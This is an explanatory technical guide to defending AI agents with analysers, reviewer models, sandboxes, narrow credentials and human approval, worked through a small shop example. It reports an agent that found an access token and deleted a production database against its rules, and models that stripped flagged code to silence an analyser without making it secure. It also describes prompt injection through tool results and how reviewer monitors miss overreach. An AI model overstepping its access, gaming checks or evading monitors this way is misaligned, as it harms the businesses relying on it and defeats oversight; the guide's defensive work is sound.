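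A model judge may do better than static analysers. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that its judge beat them by a wide margin on 142 human-labelled programs. Static analysers are still cheap and quick to run, and a team can reasonably use a few precise rules to stop particular mistakes, but it shouldn't treat a clean report as evidence that the code is secure.

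### Returning alerts to the model

When a harness blocks a script, it can send the model the reason. Lunghi and colleagues tried this with the code analyser Semgrep. Whenever Semgrep flagged a line, their harness removed the line, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue from there.

The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4% with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy. Two older Qwen models did not benefit. They could often replace a library with a safer one, but tended to break the program when the fix required reorganising it.

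The models also acted on alerts they should have ignored. BaxBench requires each web application to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep flags that setting. The prompt told the models to ignore any alert that conflicted with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which left the application unreachable. A developer should filter out such alerts before they reach the model, because telling the models to ignore them rarely worked.

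Repeating the process until the alerts stop can also leave code insecure. Lunghi and colleagues compared four methods that used an analyser's alerts, each on three models. On RiskyPy, all 12 combinations produced significantly more working programs without alerts, but only two produced significantly more programs that were both working and secure. The models had often removed the pattern that the analyser recognised without making the program secure.

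### What no analyser can decide

Better rules would reduce these errors, but no analyser can answer every question about every program. If we add a last line that deletes an order to a program that otherwise leaves orders alone, the new program deletes an order only if the original finishes. An analyser that could always tell whether a program will ever delete an order could therefore also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

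An analyser can still be right about many programs, but it can't avoid both kinds of error on every program, so a developer has to choose which kind to accept. The shop's allow-lists check something simpler, which names and constructs appear in the script. That check always gives an answer, but it makes the harness refuse some harmless scripts. Simplifying the language also helps. If scripts can loop only over finite lists and can't define functions that call themselves, every script must eventually finish, though it may take a long time.

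Other questions cannot be answered until the program runs, because the answers depend on data. Yang gives the example of a command that uploads whatever another program passes to it. Whether the upload is harmless or disastrous depends on the contents, which do not appear in the command.

The same can happen in the shop with a script that passes every check. Suppose a staff member asks for a list of this week's delivery notes, and one customer has typed her card number into her note. CodeQL could trace the notes from the database to the printed report, but it could not find the card number, because the number isn't in the script. The harness would have to scan the finished report before showing it to anyone.

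## Using a second model to review proposed actions

The shop could add a rule to stop the mistaken £42 refund for the £24 kettle, but it can't foresee every way an agent might misread a customer. If a customer with two open orders writes "please cancel my order", the rules may permit the agent to cancel either one.

A model reviewer can compare a proposed action with a request written in ordinary language, so it might notice that a customer who asked to cancel an order never said which one, even if the shop has no rule for ambiguous cancellations. But it is less predictable than a policy engine, and it too can misread the customer.

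The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. They approved 93% of the prompts, often after they had stopped paying close attention. Auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, passes most of these decisions to a reviewer model.

### Which actions reach the reviewer

Claude Code sorts actions before the reviewer gets involved. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order, in which the first matching step decides:

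1. The user's own rules allow some actions, refuse others and require a prompt for others.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory run without review, with a few exceptions.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The second step saves time on routine work, and Anthropic points out that developers can inspect those edits later through version control.

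Auto mode suspends some of the user's permission rules while it is on. Many users had allowed their agent to run any Python command, for example, and leaving that rule active would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in force, but Anthropic warns that even these can let through a destructive option the user didn't anticipate. A separate setting sends almost every shell command to the reviewer, which delays each one.

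The shop could run its checks in a similar sequence. Looking up an order needs no review, and the policy engine can block a forbidden refund without calling the reviewer. The reviewer would examine only refunds that the rules permit, and it could not approve one that the policy engine had blocked.

### How the reviewer weighs a request

The reviewer is instructed to judge an action by its effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands together, the reviewer treats them as one action.

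Anthropic groups the reviewer's rules into four levels:

| Level | Effect | Can the user's request override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks actions such as sending private data to an outside service | No |
| Soft deny | Blocks destructive or risky actions | Yes, if it is specific enough |
| Allow | Makes exceptions to soft-deny rules | Not applicable |
| Explicit intent | Clears a remaining soft block | Not applicable |

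A user's request counts as explicit intent only if it describes the action itself. For example, one soft-deny rule covers a *force push*, which can overwrite the history of a shared code repository. A user can authorise one by writing "force-push this branch", but not by writing "clean up the repo". By the same standard, a customer with two orders would need to specify which one to cancel, as in "cancel order 48213", because "please cancel my order" could refer to either.

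A user can also tighten the rules in conversation. If she writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But the reviewer finds this instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

### What the reviewer receives

In Anthropic's March 2026 design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools.

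The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's prose, because that prose could sway it toward a bad decision. An agent trying to delete a shared resource may write that the resource is "definitely agent-owned", and a reviewer that reads this may accept the claim. Withholding tool results also makes the reviewer harder to manipulate, since planted instructions usually enter through them. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address and the agent follows it, the reviewer receives the resulting command but not the file, and can still detect that the user never requested it.

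The reviewer became worse at detecting overreach when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read. Withholding these and the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Withholding tool results also hides useful facts. If the agent wants to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or invented it. The shop would have the same problem with the £42 refund. The kettle's price is in the order record, so a reviewer who saw only the customer's message and the refund call would have no reason to object.

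Anthropic has since restored some information to the reviewer from sources other than the agent. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer. Developers can also attach notes for the reviewer to a tool's result. The shop's harness could likewise look up the kettle's price in the database and pass it to the reviewer as a trusted fact, without the return note or the agent's explanation.

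The agent still has to read tool results. A separate detector scans them first and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to redirect the agent.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent treats the first one's instructions as if a user had written them, so everything it does appears authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison, and reviews the second agent's work again at the end.

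### Why the second stage cuts false blocks and raises misses

The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information and reasons through it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely delays Claude Code.

Anthropic tested this design in March 2026 with its Sonnet 4.6 model as the reviewer:

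| Test | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

False blocks fall and misses rise because the second stage receives only flagged actions and can only confirm or clear each flag. When it clears a flag, it removes a false block if the action was acceptable and creates a miss if the action was bad. It can't catch bad actions that the first stage let through because it never receives them.

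The same reasoning gives a formula. Let *m* be the share of bad actions that the first stage misses, and *c* the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage wrongly clears. The total miss rate is then:

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

The combined miss rate can't be lower than *m*, the first stage's miss rate. For overreach, *m* is 6.6% and the combined rate is 17%, so *c*, the share of correct flags that the second stage clears, is about 11%. The second stage is useful because it clears a much larger share of the false flags, about 95%, given that false blocks fell from 8.5% to 0.4%.

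Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the same error rates apply. Among 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would stop about nine of the ten dangerous ones, along with roughly 850 acceptable ones. With both stages, Claude Code would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 acceptable ones. Most blocks would still be mistakes, but there would be few enough for developers to tolerate.

The 17% represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The sample includes only overreach that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it may miss subtler cases.

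In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

### What happens after a block

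When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. A false block then usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes. These limits stop an agent from trying one variation after another until the reviewer makes a mistake.

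In an unattended run, there is nobody to ask, so in March Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue with other work. The shop would probably do better to pass the conversation to a member of staff, since a customer is waiting for an answer. The guardrails that Naik and colleagues tested send a person the whole history and the feedback the agent has received, so that person can see what the agent tried.

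Auto mode fails closed, so Claude Code refuses the action if the reviewer returns no usable verdict.

### The comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the reviewer with 1,053 paid testers who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

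The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the testers weren't protecting their own code and may have cared less about the outcome. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often either side would have stopped a safe one. Overreach is harder to spot than these obvious commands, so the earlier miss rate of 17% is probably a better guide to it than the 11% here.

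Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at a severity comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. For example, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode before changing live infrastructure.

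Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its session records. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is working, but the figure would include mistaken blocks as well as correct ones.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that tested auto mode under attack. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never received some of these attacks, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

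Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing to prevent. The benefit of a reviewer was clearer in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Results on fixed tests may not hold against attackers who adapt to the defence.

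Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The reviewer now normally runs on Sonnet 5 and has more rules, so the March error rates describe an older version. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

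### Commands whose text hides their effect

A reviewing model can assess only the input it receives, and a command's text may reveal little about what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever steps are listed under `clean` in the project's Makefile, which may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on both ordinary and hidden harm. On 682 programming tasks, agents caused harm in 19.7% of cases with no approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both the agent and the reviewer, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's reviewer. The runs without approval also used different surrounding software, which may account for part of the gap.

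A second test contained 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote files. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues then gave one reviewer different kinds of information:

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
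|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the reviewer more of the conversation made it stricter, but it still couldn't tell a dangerous command from a similar-looking safe one. Predicting the commands' effects didn't help it distinguish them either, and only observing those effects did.

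Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs the proposed command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. The reviewer then decides whether to keep the result. If the reviewer rejects it, Caper restores the earlier copy and sends the agent the reason. A typical decision took about three seconds.

The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy. The shop could run a report on a copy of its orders and inspect what changed, but it can't send a customer £24 as a test. For refunds, the reviewer has to rely on the call itself and on facts from the shop's records.

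### AlignmentCheck and Task Adherence

Meta and Microsoft give their reviewers more of the agent's record than Anthropic does. Meta's reviewer, AlignmentCheck, compares the agent's reasoning and everything it has done so far with the user's stated goal. It is meant to detect when planted text has diverted the agent from that goal.

Reading the agent's reasoning can expose a problem early. If the shop's agent is answering a question about delivery and starts reasoning about changing the customer's email address, AlignmentCheck could flag this before the agent makes a suspicious call. But the reviewer also reads, and could be misled by, any false justification the agent has written. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary, because a reviewer can still check the actions of an agent that hides its reasoning, and the reasoning may reveal an agent's aim when its actions look harmless.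 When Meta released AlignmentCheck in April 2025, Chennabasappa and colleagues called it "still experimental".

To use Microsoft's hosted Task Adherence service, an application sends a list of the available tools and the conversation so far, including tool calls and results. The service returns a true-or-false flag called `taskRiskDetected`. If the flag is true, the response also includes an explanation of the problem, such as an agent trying to send a document to outsiders when the user asked only for a draft.

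In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks how much mobile data she has used this month, and the agent prepares to change her data plan. The agent may have permission both to look up her usage and to change her plan, but only the lookup answers her question. In another example, a user asks the agent to write an email, and the agent prepares to send it. A hosted content filter would find nothing harmful in either case.

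Task Adherence issues a warning but doesn't block anything itself. When Microsoft introduced the feature, *Keeping Agents on Track* (katelynrothney, 2025) explained that the developer chooses whether to log the warning, stop the call or ask a person.

| | Auto mode | AlignmentCheck | Task Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | Withheld | Included | Included if the application sends it |
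| Tool results | Withheld | Included | Included if the application sends them |
| After a warning | Claude Code refuses the action | The application decides | The application decides |

For the £42 refund, the shop could send Task Adherence the order record so that it can detect that the kettle cost £24. But the shop might also send a return note containing a stranger's instructions. It can reduce that risk by choosing which tool results to include.

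Microsoft has tested Task Adherence in English and warns that quality may vary in other languages. The service returns an error if the input exceeds 100,000 characters, which could happen in a long support conversation. The harness should then stop the action rather than treat the error as approval. Microsoft's documentation uses a preview version of the service and gives no error rates, so the shop would have to measure them on its own past conversations.

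### Feedback that lets the agent revise its plan

Simply blocking a proposed action can stop an attack but leave the customer without help. If a product review contains planted instructions, the agent should ignore them and finish answering the customer's question.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system built around this problem. Its reviewer, Tri-Guard, gives one of three responses. *Proceed* runs the action. *Refuse* ends a task that is harmful in itself. *Update* returns an explanation so that the agent can drop the harmful part of its plan and keep the rest. Tri-Guard then checks the new plan. TRIAD allows up to three revisions at each step, but one was enough to reach a decision in about 93% of cases.

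Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard on records of 5,288 agent runs, with explanations that GPT-5.4 had written. They then tested it with four agents on tasks containing planted instructions, either in the user's request or in a tool's result:

| Reviewer | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| The same base model without the extra training | 5.5% | 26.4% |
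| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% |

The middle row shows that adding a third response, asking for a revision, isn't enough. The untrained model had this option but still refused so often that agents completed few tasks. Training corrected this but almost doubled the share of successful attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the tool. The shop might accept the added risk for answering product questions but not for changing the address on an account.

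The average also combines very different results from different agents. When the planted text was in a tool's result, the Qwen3-32B agent completed 1.6% of its tasks without a reviewer and 61.6% with Tri-Guard. GPT-5.1 went only from 70.4% to 72.8%, although successful attacks on it fell from 27.4% to 11.4%. A shop with a capable agent should therefore expect better protection but perhaps little improvement in completed tasks. Each review and each revision also adds a delay.

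Feedback can also help an agent that operates software through its screen. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a reviewer that distinguishes unsafe actions from merely unrelated ones. The reviewer blocks both and returns a short explanation, and the agent then proposes a different action from the same screen.

### Whether a reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses

The reviewer is also a language model, often from the same company as the agent it checks. Planted text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer, and both may misinterpret a request in the same way. When their errors overlap, the reviewer adds less protection than its error rate suggests.

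Anthropic restricts what the reviewer receives. Even if both models are equally easy to fool, a return note can't directly mislead a reviewer that never reads it. This is a good defence against planted text and the agent's own justifications, and Anthropic's tests of other combinations support it.

The separation isn't complete, though. Auto mode's reviewer now reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent also reads. Anthropic presents this as a convenience because one line, such as "never force push", guides both models, but a bad instruction in the file would reach both as well. Planted text can also reach the reviewer if the agent copies it into a tool call.

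Restricting the reviewer's inputs doesn't prevent errors of judgment that it shares with the agent. When the agent took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, the reviewer had the user's exact words and made the same mistake. A reviewer from a different company might avoid some of these errors, but it would still lack any facts missing from its inputs. When Wu and colleagues used an agent and a reviewer from different companies, auto mode's design still let most of the hidden harm through.

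Even a hard-deny rule depends on the reviewer's judgment, because Anthropic writes these rules in ordinary language and the reviewer must recognise when one applies. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells administrators to use a permission rule instead. Ordinary software enforces the permission rule before the action reaches the reviewer, and nothing the user or the agent writes can override it.

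## Sandboxes, narrow permissions and human approval

Every check described so far lets some bad actions through, and a company that handles enough requests will eventually encounter a bad action that passes them all. Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort in this area into *containment*, which limits what an agent can do even when no check detects a problem.

Containment also helps when the user's own request is the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes an exercise in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer comparing the action with the request would have found that they matched, but a block on outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer.

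These limits are much easier to build in at the start. If the shop gives `run_report` a live database connection, staff will soon depend on reports that need it, and removing the connection will break those reports.

### A sandbox for `run_report`

The script that adds up a customer's coffee purchases needs only her orders. Before running it, the harness can copy those orders into a file, and `read_orders` can read the file instead of the database. The script then needs no password or network access. If the model writes a script that tries to delete every order under £500, it can't reach the database.

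With Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolation, the limits could look like this:

| Limit | How the shop sets it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Files | `--read-only`, plus one read-only folder with the script and the orders | Reading or changing the shop's other files |
| Network | `--network=none` | Sending the orders elsewhere or reaching internal systems |
| Memory and processes | `--memory=512m --pids-limit=32` | Slowing or crashing the host machine |
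| Time | The harness kills the sandbox after 20 seconds | Endless loops |
| Credentials | The harness passes none in | Theft of passwords and keys |
| Disposal | `--rm` deletes the sandbox after the run | Leftover files reaching the next customer's report |

No analyser can determine for every script whether it will finish, but a time limit stops any script that runs too long. The harness should also cap the length of the output, because a script can print a great deal in 20 seconds.

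The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with network access could send out any private key it can read, while an agent with free access to files could tamper with the sandbox and gain network access. Within Anthropic, adding both limits to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands within those limits no longer needed approval.

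Some tools need network access. A programming agent, for example, has to send its changes to a code repository. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code keeps the real repository credential outside the sandbox, in a *proxy* (a program that relays requests). The sandbox holds a different credential that works only with the proxy. The proxy checks each request, including which branch it would change, before attaching the real credential.

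An allow-list of web domains can still let an agent send data to an attacker through an approved domain. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needed to connect to Anthropic's servers to function, so they were on its list. InfoQ reports that an outside researcher showed how a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents through those servers to an attacker's account. Anthropic now uses a proxy that accepts only the credential issued to the agent's sandbox.

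Users often switch a sandbox off when it gets in the way. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files and found 41 in which the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Several products offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users towards disabling the sandbox. `run_report` should have no such fallback, since the agent can write another script if one fails inside the sandbox.

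### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

The table's limits are only as strong as the barrier that enforces them. On a Linux server, programs reach files, memory and the network by making requests, called *system calls*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Three common kinds of sandbox differ in which kernel receives those requests:

| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What a script would have to defeat to escape |
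|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, or a mistake in the container's settings |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, but only through gVisor's own limited requests | gVisor and the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware, through a *hypervisor* that divides it up | The hypervisor |

An ordinary container restricts which files, processes and networks a program can see. The program still shares a kernel with the host, so a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape the container.

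gVisor is an open-source program that takes the kernel's place. It answers the script's system calls with its own code and passes none of them straight to the host. When it needs something from the host, it makes a request of its own from a short permitted list. Its developers say an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the Linux kernel, which share no code. A program can't use any Linux feature that gVisor hasn't rebuilt, so the shop should test its reports there first.

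A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system. The gVisor developers call this the gold standard for isolation, though it uses more memory and has to start a whole kernel.

On Anthropic's website, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container. Claude Code relies on restrictions built into the developer's operating system, while Cowork runs code in a virtual machine because its users are less likely than developers to be able to judge a shell command. By the same reasoning, the shop should choose gVisor or a virtual machine for `run_report`, since strangers can influence the scripts and nobody will read them before they run.

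None of these barriers protects data the shop puts inside the sandbox from code running there. If the harness copied every customer's orders into the sandbox, a script could print them all without escaping. A small business is probably more likely to expose data by putting too much in the sandbox than through a kernel exploit.

### Narrow and short-lived access

`issue_refund` can't run in a sealed sandbox because it has to move money, so the shop has to rely on *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. The tool only needs to refund existing payments, so its credential for the payment service should not allow it to change prices, create payments or add bank accounts.

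A credential should also expire soon after the agent stops needing it. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway, which hosts applications for other businesses. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the attackers obtained and decrypted stored customer settings from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Such settings often contain database passwords and access keys. A key that expires after 15 minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in storage the next day, although an attacker who is still inside the system may be able to steal a new one.

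Some services don't offer narrow credentials. Datta (2026) reports in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with the connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because Prisma can't make the credential read-only or limit it to certain tables. A business using such a service would have to keep the credential away from the agent and put its own small program between the agent and the service, offering only the queries the agent needs.

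Spending limits cap the total loss from many small errors. Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to £50 without a manager's approval, and a planted instruction or a software fault causes a £50 refund in each of 200 conversations. Every refund is within the rules, but the shop loses £10,000. A total limit of £500 a day would allow only ten of these refunds each day. The payment service should enforce this limit if it can, so that a fault in the harness doesn't remove it.

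### Actions that can be undone

Sometimes the simplest protection is a way to undo the damage. Zhong and colleagues could determine whether the damage was recoverable for some of the reports they studied. In 40% of those, the user permanently lost some or all of the affected data. The damage took substantial effort to repair in another 29% and was easy to repair in 31%.

Their own system, YoloFS, leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts an agent's changes. The agent works with the changed versions but cannot accept the changes itself. After each command, it also receives a list of the files that the command altered. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, but the original files were still unchanged pending the user's review.

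Disclosing a secret such as a password can't be reversed this way, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens a sensitive file but lets the agent make most changes without a prompt. The shop could apply the same distinction by letting the agent edit draft replies freely while restricting what it sends.

A delay can make an otherwise final action reversible. The shop could tell a customer that her refund is approved but wait an hour before paying, so that a check of the daily total or a fraud alert could still stop the payment. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue during that hour.

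### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its database on Railway. Its programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token (a string that works like a password) on the developer's machine and used it to send Railway a single request to delete a *volume* (storage that holds a database) belonging to the live system.

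Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours after the deletion, and that rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, said nobody had asked for the deletion and that the request did not trigger a confirmation prompt. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions without approval. Evidently, that rule was only an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

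Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agrees on the main facts. The token was valid, so Railway treated the request like any other from an automated script. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made on the website.

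TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's complaint that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. But Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Railway recovered the data, and Crane confirmed this the following Monday. Until then, PocketOS had been rebuilding its records by hand.

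Several measures could have limited the loss:

| Measure | Did it exist in April? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to the staging environment | Yes, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account | Railway refuses the request |
| A sandbox that hides the developer's other files | Yes, as a general technique | The agent never finds the token |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Only on the website | PocketOS restores the volume itself |
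| Confirmation by a person | Not in the programming interface | The request waits, and the person may or may not spot the error |

The narrow token would have been the best protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. The delay would have been the second-best protection. It would have allowed a short outage, but a missing production database is hard to overlook for 48 hours.

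It is less certain that a confirmation prompt would have helped. The request identified the volume only by a long string of letters and digits, so the developer could not have recognized it as the live database from a prompt that displayed the raw request. The prompt would have needed to name PocketOS's production database. It would also have needed to go directly to a person, because an agent that can send a deletion request can usually send a second one to confirm it.

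According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), the company extended the 48-hour delay to its API within days. It now also delays the deletion of backups.

### Pausing a run for approval

When an action does need a person, the harness has to stop the agent, perhaps for hours, and continue later without losing its place. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how its software for building agents does this:

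1. The model proposes a call to a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. The software records an interruption and does not run the tool.
2. The application receives the pending call, along with a saved copy of the run's state.
3. A person approves or rejects the call.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

The application can store the state in a database so that a manager can answer later. In its guidance for security work, OpenAI advises failing closed, which means blocking the action if nobody answers in time. The same rule suits refunds.

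The approval must apply to one exact call. Suppose a manager approves the £24 kettle refund on an order that is past the return period. If the harness records only that order 48213 has approval for a refund, the agent could resume and send £186. The harness should store the approved parameters and compare them with the call it is about to make:

```python
approval = approvals.claim(approval_id)      # succeeds only once
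if approval is None or approval.expired():
    refuse("No valid approval")
if approval.parameters != call.parameters:
    refuse("This is not the refund the manager approved")
if not policy.permits(call, current_facts(), approval):
    refuse("The rules no longer permit this refund")
issue_refund(call)
```

Claiming the approval in a single step prevents two copies of the run from using it at once. The last check is there because the facts may have changed while the run was waiting. For example, a colleague might have refunded the kettle by phone.

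### What the approver needs to know

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the contents of an approval prompt matter in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the problem is how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

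Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Parameters, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

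Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the plausible effect on unsafe approvals ranged from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. The statement also has to be correct, and the software that Hossain and colleagues built to detect such consequences missed about one in nine.

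Even with the best prompt, participants approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. People in a real business might catch more because their own money is at stake, but they might also catch fewer because they have less reason to be suspicious. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas a manager might see one bad refund in 200.

For the mistaken £186 refund, the shop's approval prompt could quote the customer's message about the kettle, give the kettle's price as £24, and add, "This refunds the whole order, including £162 for items the customer has not mentioned." The harness should generate that sentence from the order record. If the agent wrote it, the same misunderstanding could appear in both the call and the explanation.

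### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts stop reading them. This happened to the paid testers Anthropic compared with auto mode. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and users see them less often. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger.

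Users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Such a choice can allow much more than the command being approved. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Codex asked to run a long command that changed one word in one file, and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, which can rewrite any file the user can write to. Eighty of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't show what the command would do.

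Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

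The group with rules had fewer prompts (an average of 10.9 instead of 18) but blocked less overreach (39.6% instead of 59.6%). Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, only 15 were allowed automatically by an "allow" rule. Yan can't explain why people with their own rules were more lenient. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

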